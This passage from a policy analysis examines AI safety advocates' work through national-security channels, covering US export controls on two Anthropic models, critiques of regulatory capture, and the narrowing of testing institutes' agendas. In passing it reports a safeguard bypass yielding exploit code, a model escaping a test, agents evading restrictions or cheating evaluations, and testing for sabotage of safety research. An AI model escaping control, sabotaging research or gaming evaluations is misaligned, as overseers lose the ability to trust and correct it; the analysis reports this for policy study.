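On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even where there is no sign of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, thinks the judges relied too much on a dictionary and that Congress had other threats in mind. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. Any victory would come late, because the Pentagon said by early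 October that it had already stopped using the company's products.

### How a letter can control an AI model

The Commerce Department used a different power in June, the "is-informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls exports by publishing rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send one company a letter requiring a licence for particular exports. The company has to comply as soon as it gets the letter, and BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for comments first. BIS used such a letter to stop Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025.

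A "deemed export" happens when someone in the United States gives controlled technology to a foreign person there. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. If a Canadian engineer in San Francisco opens a controlled design file, her employer has exported the design to Canada. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, could use either model.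 Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, whose section on frontier models stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Checking logins wouldn't have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many firms had built the models into software tools and automated agents, so a foreign employee might use Fable 5 without knowing it. Export law gives BIS no general power to order a product off the American market, but the letter's rule about foreigners had that effect in this case.

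The legal basis was unusual. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule against exports that foreign military intelligence services might use. The second rule applies to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every country. BIS had also never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as controlled technology.

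The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export. BIS had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and the bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. BIS also avoided regulating remote access directly in its November rule on foreign data centres, so it may doubt how far its authority extends. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority.

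### What changed before 30 June

The letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, complained that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

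Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all of them could write the same code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, cutting off Fable 5 didn't deprive Chinese intelligence of this ability.

The government still had reason to worry. One bypass can lead to others, and Anthropic had described the model behind Fable 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the best human experts. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that officials were concerned about misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that on 30 June CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced AI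 models to nuclear weapons.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter exempting some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) couldn't establish what the company had done to satisfy him. By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of attempts and passed blocked requests to an older model. It also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

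Lutnick lifted the controls that day, and both models were back in use on 1 July, though only a set of American organizations could use Mythos 5. In his letter, which Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

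Anthropic described its own promises in more detail. It would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, and provide staff to help the testers. It would also tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards, provide computing power for government research, and work on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

### Whether the power worked

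Supporters of strong security powers can cite this episode. Within eighteen days of the letter, Anthropic had put a new safeguard in place and promised officials a bigger role in its future releases. By contrast, CAISI had tested models under voluntary agreements for almost two years and could not stop a release. OpenAI also held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 that month because the government asked. Refusing would have been easier if Anthropic had not just lost access to its own products.

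The effect on safety is less clear. Anthropic says the new classifier closed a minor gap, though the company has an obvious interest in calling it minor. The promise of early access to safeguards probably matters more, because outside testers might find the next weakness before the public does. But some of the promises extended work Anthropic was already doing with the government, so any improvement wasn't due entirely to Lutnick's letter.

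The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objected that the government had singled out one company while leaving other developers of similar models under a voluntary system. It also argued that restricting software restricts speech, a principle it had helped establish in the 1990s in a court challenge to export controls on encryption. It cited an open letter in which cybersecurity experts and executives warned that the controls kept defenders from using the best models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. The experts' point is hard to answer, because the government's letter took Mythos 5 away from the people who were using it for this defensive work.

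EFF was less convincing when it dismissed the danger. It conceded that Mythos might be a modest improvement on existing technology but said that others were catching up. In CAISI's July tests, however, Mythos Preview, an earlier version, was well ahead of GPT-5.5 at hacking. That lead was big enough for a government to care about, though it is weak evidence about Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

EFF left open whether the June controls were punishment or bad security policy. The evidence of a political motive is much stronger for February, when Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. In June the complaint came from Amazon's researchers, the government lifted the controls in under three weeks, and OpenAI faced limits too. The government sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after Fable 5 was out, but that might only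 be because it learned of the Amazon report after Fable 5's release.

Nobody outside the government can settle the question, because there was no published standard to compare the decision with. Lutnick wrote afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. That sounds like a licensing system, but other developers could not look up what approval requires. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could improve this by publishing a control that lists the technical features that concern it.

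Courts offer less protection here than they did in the Pentagon case. Lin found the Pentagon's designation arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main law people use to challenge federal agencies, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from that kind of review. A company that gets an is-informed letter can still argue that BIS exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Those cases are harder to win, and eighteen days is too short for most lawsuits.

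### Whether advocates could steer these powers

Safety advocates didn't create the powers that officials used against Anthropic. The supply chain laws and the Export Control Reform Act all predate CSET, and there is no sign that advocates helped write them. It would be unfair to count the Pentagon's designation against their work on chips, since Hegseth would have had the same power without that work.

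The June letter is harder to judge. Advocates had spent years persuading officials that AI was a proper subject for export controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended those controls from chips to model weights, and the letter went further. Some critics concluded that Anthropic had got what it asked for. BIS could legally have sent the letter even if nobody had restricted AI chips, but officials might not have thought to. Some of the harm therefore belongs in U, though probably not most of it.

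The two cases are stronger evidence against the idea that access lets advocates guide how officials use a power. Few organizations had better access than Anthropic. It employed Chhabra, a key architect of the chip controls, and by its own account it worked with two White House offices and several agencies while they developed the approach in Executive Order 14409. It still got no written explanation of the letter. Some of its connections counted against it, since Trump officials had complained in 2025 about its hiring of Chhabra and other people from the Biden administration. Advocates who help build a power under one president may have little say in how the next one uses it.

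Some of them have since asked courts to limit such powers, having failed to persuade officials. Saif Khan, whose CSET brief argued for export controls on chipmaking machines, joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. So did the Institute for Progress, a think tank whose research defenders of chip controls often cite. Former national security officials and retired military officers also filed briefs supporting the company. Supporting a power over exports to China is consistent with opposing the Pentagon's treatment of an American supplier.

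Anthropic won an injunction within a month of the first posts, and its technical work helped end the June controls. It had lawyers for two lawsuits and engineers who could build a new classifier in two weeks. A small developer, or a nonprofit that had fallen out with the government, would not have those lawyers or engineers.

On the day of the letter, the company repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would come closer to that than the letter did. But the act's bar on other officials restricting a model would cover only restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter was about exports that might help foreign military intelligence, so BIS might still be able to send a similar letter after the act became law.

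## The cost to credibility

Safety advocates depend on being believed, because most of the harms they warn about haven't happened yet. If working with national-security institutions makes legislators, engineers or voters trust advocates less, the advocates lose influence in every other channel. That loss belongs in C, the term in the earlier comparison for what advocates gave up elsewhere.

### The fellows in Congress

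In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people in technology policy and helps them find temporary posts. The three senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows worked at the Defense Department, RAND and CSET. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such salaries.

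The critics' main complaint was a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the network would persuade Congress to license developers of advanced AI, which would protect the companies already in the lead.

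Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program pursued no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners".

Fortune (2023) exaggerated when it summarized the story as one of covert influence. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship publicly and named congressional and executive offices as possible hosts. But some of the network's work was less public. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, said he had shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients of one email to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal wasn't final. Anyone who looked could find out who paid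 the fellows, but a senator reading a fellow's memo might not have known about the funder's ties to AI companies.

People with opposite politics found the story useful. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation called the funder "left-wing", while the progressive news show TYT (2023) emphasized the Silicon Valley billionaires.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies get the government to write rules that serve the companies' interests, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, complained that an "AI safety industrial complex" was using California to make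 law for the whole country (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. But Sacks and Krishnan were mainly angry about state laws, so it would be wrong to blame their hostility on Anthropic's national-security work, though that work evidently hadn't earned the company much goodwill.

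Nvidia's attack the month before had more to do with the security channels. The New York Times' *Nvidia Comes Out Swinging as Congress Weighs Limits on China* described the company's campaign against the GAIN AI Act, which would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Nvidia, which had as much as $50 billion in annual sales to China at stake, portrayed the Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia from "A.I. doomers". It also called Biden's AI Diffusion Rule "doomer science fiction", according to Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. The Senate still passed its defense bill with the measure in it a month later.

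Sacks left his post as AI czar in March 2026 but kept up the criticism. In July he opposed treating Chinese open-weight models as stolen technology and said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September he told the two companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel". Suspicion of a company can also spread to the people who check its work. The same article reports that Sacks questioned the independence of METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models.

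Some on the left share this worry too. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying AI needs no regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Amodei says Anthropic tries to avoid burdening smaller rivals with regulation, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt developers with low revenue or small training budgets (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, follows that pattern. If Anthropic wanted to use regulation against smaller rivals, one would expect it to favour rules that burden them.

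That defense doesn't work for chip export controls, which don't exempt small Chinese competitors. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *What the Trump-Anthropic fight reveals about US policy during AI race* accuses Amodei of wanting barriers to entry, then turns to his support for chip controls. Anthropic gains commercially from those controls, whatever its motives. So the charge of capture is weak against the domestic rules that Sacks attacks most often, but stronger against chip controls, the security measure that many advocates consider their biggest success.

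Sacks's critics have questioned his interests too. Gizmodo noted that Craft Ventures, which he co-founded, had invested in a company that makes AI tools for federal contractors. Sacks and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings. Neither side's financial interests settle who is right about regulation.

### The critique from the left

Jacobin, a socialist magazine, has criticized the alliance between safety advocates and China hawks for years. *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) called longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, key players in the October 2022 chip controls. *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) claimed that CSET appeared to have carefully directed those controls. That overstates CSET's role, because much of the political will for the controls came from elsewhere.

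In June 2026, after the government cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* argued that the company and the White House were "less divided than they may seem". In its view, the episode showed a growing consensus that AI is a tool for competition between great powers.

There is good evidence for this. Anthropic says openly that democracies must lead in AI. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described an "entente strategy" in which allied countries would build AI quickly and keep key chips from their rivals. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, authoritarian countries would then get AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies, and would otherwise face a militarily superior alliance. Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon was a serious disagreement about how the state may use AI, but it won't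 reassure someone who objects to the rivalry with China itself.

Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) argues that the industry uses fear of China to fend off regulation. This describes some of the advocates' opponents better than the advocates themselves. In 2024 a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". But advocates who had justified chip controls by the need to stay ahead of China were poorly placed to object to that kind of argument.

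### Whether safety arguments lowered military standards

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) makes the more technical argument that AI companies and safety organizations have replaced proven safety engineering methods with weaker ones, and that this now puts the military at risk. Khlaaf and West both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry.

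Their model is how engineers judge the safety of nuclear plants and aircraft. Legislators and regulators first decide how much risk the public will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers then have to show that a particular system meets the limit in its intended setting. They present their evidence in a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a specific job. On one standard scale, a level 2 safety system may fail at most once in 100 times it is needed, and a level 4 system at most once in 10,000.

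AI has no agreed limit on acceptable risk. Khlaaf and West argue that, without one, developers have used their own methods while keeping the traditional names. In Google DeepMind's safety framework, for instance, safety cases help set targets, whereas a traditional safety case shows that a system meets an existing target. Some proposals call for evidence that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or specifying how unlikely it has to be. Testers also rely on general benchmarks, which Khlaaf and West consider as unhelpful as certifying a vehicle without knowing what kind of vehicle it is.

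Finally, Khlaaf and West argue that talk of an arms race and existential risk makes hasty adoption look worthwhile, so the armed forces accept systems that traditional tests would reject. Their main example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate large AI models. It tested general capabilities, and the Pentagon followed it with a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". Yet the Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and didn't recommend them for operations.

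Khlaaf and West are right that an AI model's safety depends on the job it is given. A hacking benchmark doesn't measure whether a model can tell an ambulance from a missile launcher. They are also right that limits are missing, because Congress set no minimum standard for the Pentagon's own assessments of AI models.

Khlaaf and West are less convincing about who is responsible, because they treat two fears as one. People who fear losing a race usually want the military to adopt AI faster, while people who fear losing control of AI usually want it to slow down. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put speed ahead of alignment, so it overrode the safety advocates' concern rather than relying on it. When Amodei refused to supply Claude for autonomous weapons, he said it wasn't reliable enough, which is the kind of judgement about a specific use that Khlaaf and West want. The criticism partly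 fits Anthropic, which sold Claude to defense agencies and wants democracies to adopt AI faster. But while Task Force Lima shows that the Pentagon liked quick experiments, it doesn't show that safety advocates gave it the idea.

Khlaaf and West also set aside loss of control as speculative and impossible to verify. That position became harder to defend after an OpenAI model broke out of a test in July 2026. Traditional methods need a defined use and a defined environment, and a model that has escaped from its test has neither. The Pentagon needs to test both what a model could do and whether it is good enough for a particular job. Advocates who call the first kind of test "safety" without mentioning the second give experienced safety engineers a reason to distrust them.

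### Several motives, one rule

Some supporters of chip controls fear uncontrolled AI, some fear China, and others want to protect American industry. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) found that the controls had created rival alliances that cut across party lines. A supporter can also have more than one motive. Silicon Ranch supports the controls both to reduce existential risk and to hinder surveillance and human rights abuses by authoritarian governments.

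Support for chip controls is poor evidence of a group's motives, because groups motivated by safety and groups motivated by rivalry with China are both likely to back them. Suppose an observer thinks a group is equally likely to have either motive. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a safety group has an 80% chance of backing the controls and a hawkish group has a 95% chance. If the group backs them, the probability that it cares mainly about safety falls from 50% to 46%, since 80 / (80 + 95) ≈ 0.46.

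Now suppose the group also backs a law requiring American developers to report accidents, and that a safety group would back such a law 90% of the time and a hawkish group 30%. If the two choices are otherwise independent, the probability that this is a safety group rises to about 72%. Observers learn most from cases where the two motives conflict. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon is good evidence that it wants more than an American victory, because a company that cared only about beating China would probably have agreed.

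Talking a lot about risk is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company trying to frighten the government into regulating its rivals would do the same. The Financial Times counted five words about risk, regulation or restrictions in every 1,000 that Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman, according to Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026).

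Advocates sometimes make the problem worse by making whichever argument will persuade their audience. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation promoted the GAIN AI Act as a win for economic competitiveness and national security. His group's campaign against preempting state AI laws is much better evidence that it cares about safety. Transformer's criticism is notable because the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

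### Has trust fallen?

Hostile articles show that safety advocates have critics, but they can't show how many people stopped trusting the advocates. A good test would compare how much similar people trusted the advocates before and after the move into chip policy, and would separate the effect of that move from the effects of other developments in AI. The case for a decline in trust rests on individual examples instead.

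Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in 2023 that frontier models "freaked" him out. By 2024 he was co-chairing the House's AI task force and wanted to know exactly what the threat was before he would legislate, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. He complained that the warnings were vague, but didn't mention the advocates' ties to security agencies. Technology companies had also been lobbying hard against the warnings.

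Other examples suggest the opposite. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes a growing movement of AI sceptics whose objections range from job losses to theology. The EFF, a civil-liberties group, filed a brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. In August 2026 Sanders wrote to AI companies, agreeing with their warning that nobody could fully understand, predict or control their technology but accusing them of betraying their own safety commitments. Amodei told critics that the public's hostility to AI was "a crisis of trust" and that the industry hadn't yet delivered the benefits it promised. Advocates who work for AI companies or take their money may be distrusted too, whether or not they work with the Pentagon.

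Defenders reply that every coalition mixes motives. Parents, unions and faith leaders joined safety groups in opposing preemption, though not all for the same reasons. This is a good argument when the partners want the same result, but it is weaker when one of them wants to use that result for something the advocates oppose, as when an official backs chip controls to race faster.

Defenders of this approach can also say the advocates disclosed their reasons. Open Philanthropy published its worries about accidents and arms races when it funded CSET, and Anthropic has explained at length why it supports export controls. But the government's announcement of the 2022 controls left out the safety reasons. Someone who read it and later learned who had helped write the rules could reasonably feel misled, even though the funder had been open.

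The best reply is that security-minded officials listened when others didn't. In September 2023 Alstott testified about existential risks from AI to a Senate subcommittee on homeland security. Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said such testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". RAND's long record of defense research probably made the warning easier for him to accept. Gaining Romney's trust may have helped an advocate more than losing Raji's hurt, because any law in 2023 needed Republican votes in the Senate.

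## The narrowing of the safety agenda

Security officials have taken up some of the safety advocates' warnings much more readily than others. Hacking and biological weapons come up in nearly every official document on AI testing, while discrimination, jobs and privacy have mostly dropped out since 2025. Loss of control, which worries many advocates most, has been included at some times and left out at others. Working through security channels may therefore draw attention to one part of AI safety and away from the rest.

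### Two institutes change their names

Britain's science and technology department (DSIT) set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute's mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute's early tests were to cover four areas: abilities that could help malicious people, harm to society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control. Harm to society included biased outputs, invasions of privacy and damage to democracy.

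Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the UK's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would start a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", which other parts of his department were handling.

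Officials presented this as a clarification. Kyle's statement to Parliament, DSIT's *AI Security Institute* (2025), referred to "the priorities they have always focussed on". Fortune (2025) reported that Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, insisted its focus "from the start has been on security". This may accurately describe how the staff spent their time, but it doesn't match the founding document, which included harm to society as one of the four areas. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

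The American institute dropped "safety" from its name that June without adding "security". President Biden's October 2024 memorandum had told it to test whether models could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or carry out harmful actions on their own. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) named three "demonstrable risks": cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It omitted harmful actions by models themselves, except for models from adversaries.

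Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He evidently thought Biden's officials had stretched the idea of security too far, whereas critics of his policy think he made it too narrow.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" towards innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie was right that the testing for hacking and weapons would continue. But for someone mainly worried about loss of control, Carvao's description was more accurate.

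### What the documents cover

The table compares the two British documents with Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Lutnick's statement. The American comparison is a little unfair, because Biden's order covered the whole government while Lutnick's statement was about only one small centre.

| Topic | UK, 2023 | UK, 2025 | US, 2023 | US, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
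| Biological and chemical misuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model theft | Yes | No | Yes | Not by name |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accidents and unreliability | Partly | Left to others | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | Yes | Left to others | Yes | No |
| Jobs | Foreword only | No | Yes | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Lutnick's list begins with "such as", so it doesn't forbid other topics. The centre's staff could study loss of control and call it a risk to national security. But the word "demonstrable" makes this harder, because a harm that hasn't happened yet is difficult to demonstrate. An advocate in June 2025 could point to laboratory experiments, but couldn't point to a model that had escaped from a test and attacked another company until the summer of 2026.

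### Why a threat needs an adversary

Security, unlike safety, implies a hostile actor. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published on the day of the British announcement, notes that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both. The center, an American advocacy group, feared that the British institute would now address only harms with "a clear perpetrator". It compared this to ignoring whether an aeroplane is safe and worrying only about who the pilot is.

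Agencies have practical reasons for this preference. The NSA protects government networks, so its staff know how to check whether a model can break into one. The Bureau of Industry and Security can act only when something counts as an export. Neither agency has any reason to check whether a model turns down qualified job applicants because of their names, and an official who tried might struggle to justify the expense. When a testing institute borrows experts and classified information from such agencies, it gets better at testing for the risks they already work on.

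Suppose an AI system that runs a water-treatment plant adds too much chlorine. If a foreign hacker caused it, several security agencies would want to know. If the system misread a sensor, the case would probably go to the drinking-water regulator, which might have nobody who understands AI. The water is equally dangerous in both cases. Some of the remedies are also the same, such as a fixed upper limit on the dose, so work on attacks can also prevent accidents. But that work does little about a hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that flatters someone into a bad decision.

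In an analysis of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% did not involve an attacker. Typical problems included user error, discrimination and systems making decisions without authorization. Andrea Brennen, who works at In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, cites the analysis in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026). The incidents came from public media reports, so the sample leaves out any attacks that victims kept quiet. It also ends before ChatGPT's release.

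The 95% figure measures the frequency of incidents, not their severity. With 19 accidents for every attack, attacks would cause half the total harm if the average attack did 19 times as much harm as the average accident. That is quite possible if the attacks include an engineered pandemic and the accidents are mostly bad decisions about individuals. So security agencies probably overlook most AI incidents, but those incidents may not account for most of the expected harm.

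Secrecy narrows the agenda further. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) expects companies to learn their own models' scores on the classified hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409. But academics, journalists, smaller AI companies and even many cybersecurity staff at critical infrastructure companies won't know where the threshold is or how officials chose it. Hickok also notes that the order treats data almost entirely as something for criminals to steal. It doesn't mention privacy, although it could give an intelligence agency early access to systems trained on huge amounts of information about ordinary people.

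Published tests are useful to people who study other problems. A researcher reading the records of a hacking test might notice that the model ignored its instructions or invented a result. The American centre has written on a NIST-hosted research blog about AI agents that cheat in evaluations, and that work is relevant to anyone who wants reliable AI. When a test is classified, outsiders can't make such discoveries or point out if it measured the wrong thing.

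### Guarding the laboratory or fixing the model

"AI security" can mean keeping spies out of AI companies or making AI systems hard to manipulate. One criticism of the national-security approach is that it favours the first. An official who regards American models as a strategic asset will want to stop China from stealing them. But a well-guarded model may still obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, or reveal confidential text from its training data. Programmers can usually patch an ordinary software flaw, but a flaw in what a model has learned may require retraining, and sometimes the owner has to accept the risk.

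AI Now raised a related worry about the British institute's partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. It saw the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of frontier models, and warned that these models' inherent cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security.

This criticism fits some measures better than others. The 2026 defense act and *Superintelligence Strategy* both sought to prevent model theft, but neither of the 2025 documents in the table lists it as a priority. The American centre also tests AI agents for hijacking, and NIST lists an initiative to help agents work securely on their users' behalf, so the testing agencies have done a fair amount of work on the second kind of security. Advocates might reasonably worry more about the Pentagon because it prefers speed.

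### How loss of control came back

The British institute is the best evidence that a security mandate needn't exclude loss of control. In the letter explaining the new name, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain couldn't safely ignore this.

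The AI Security Institute still studies how reliably AI systems behave as intended, how people can control systems that are somewhat misaligned, and whether models can copy themselves or evade control. It also studies how AI influences people's views and how well society can cope with widespread AI. On 27 April 2026 it published an update on testing whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The next day it announced a paper that found that the way people phrase their input affects sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Neither sabotage nor sycophancy requires a human adversary, so the Center for AI Policy's fear about perpetrators has not come true in Britain.

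The AI Security Institute, now part of the Cabinet Office, describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", with no mention of security. Its list of research areas doesn't include discrimination. The list also doesn't show how much money or how many people each area gets, so work on loss of control may have grown or shrunk since 2023.

In the United States, interest in accidents survived in less prominent places. President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, a month after Lutnick's statement, called for planning so that "if systems fail", the effects on critical services are small (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). The plan led to a workshop in May 2026 with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on the discussions. The report covers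 misuse, malfunction and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term.) The workshop took place two months before OpenAI's model escaped from its test, so that incident didn't prompt it.

In October the NSA (2026) joined the testing centre and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten practices for handling "control incidents" during model testing, in which an AI agent takes a significant real-world action "outside of the user's intent". The NSA's three examples are an agent that gets around restrictions to reach unauthorized systems, one that moves sensitive data, and one that exploits a weakness to break in.

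Three security and standards agencies now tell companies to prepare for harm that no human intended, which is a real change from the June 2025 list. But all three examples are things a hacker would do. Loss of control seems to have become easier for the agencies to handle once they could treat the model as the intruder. A model that quietly sabotages its developer's safety research, which the British institute tests for, fits that pattern less well.

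The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee, which is supposed to plan for artificial general intelligence, is weaker evidence because there was still no public sign of it at the end of June 2026.

### Did the omitted topics have a chance?

Defenders of the security channels reply that the omitted topics had little chance in Washington anyway. They are probably right about discrimination. Many Republicans disliked that part of Biden's AI policy for reasons unrelated to China, and Lutnick's complaint about censorship shows how strongly some of them felt. The advocates who went into security work had mostly been concerned with catastrophes, so their move took few people away from research on bias. The topic could also be handled elsewhere, since Kyle left it to another part of his department and American states were free to legislate on it.

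The reply is less convincing about jobs, because Amodei listed data on AI's effects on employment among the measures that advocates had thought they could get. The reply is weaker still on accidents, because both parties want reliable power grids.

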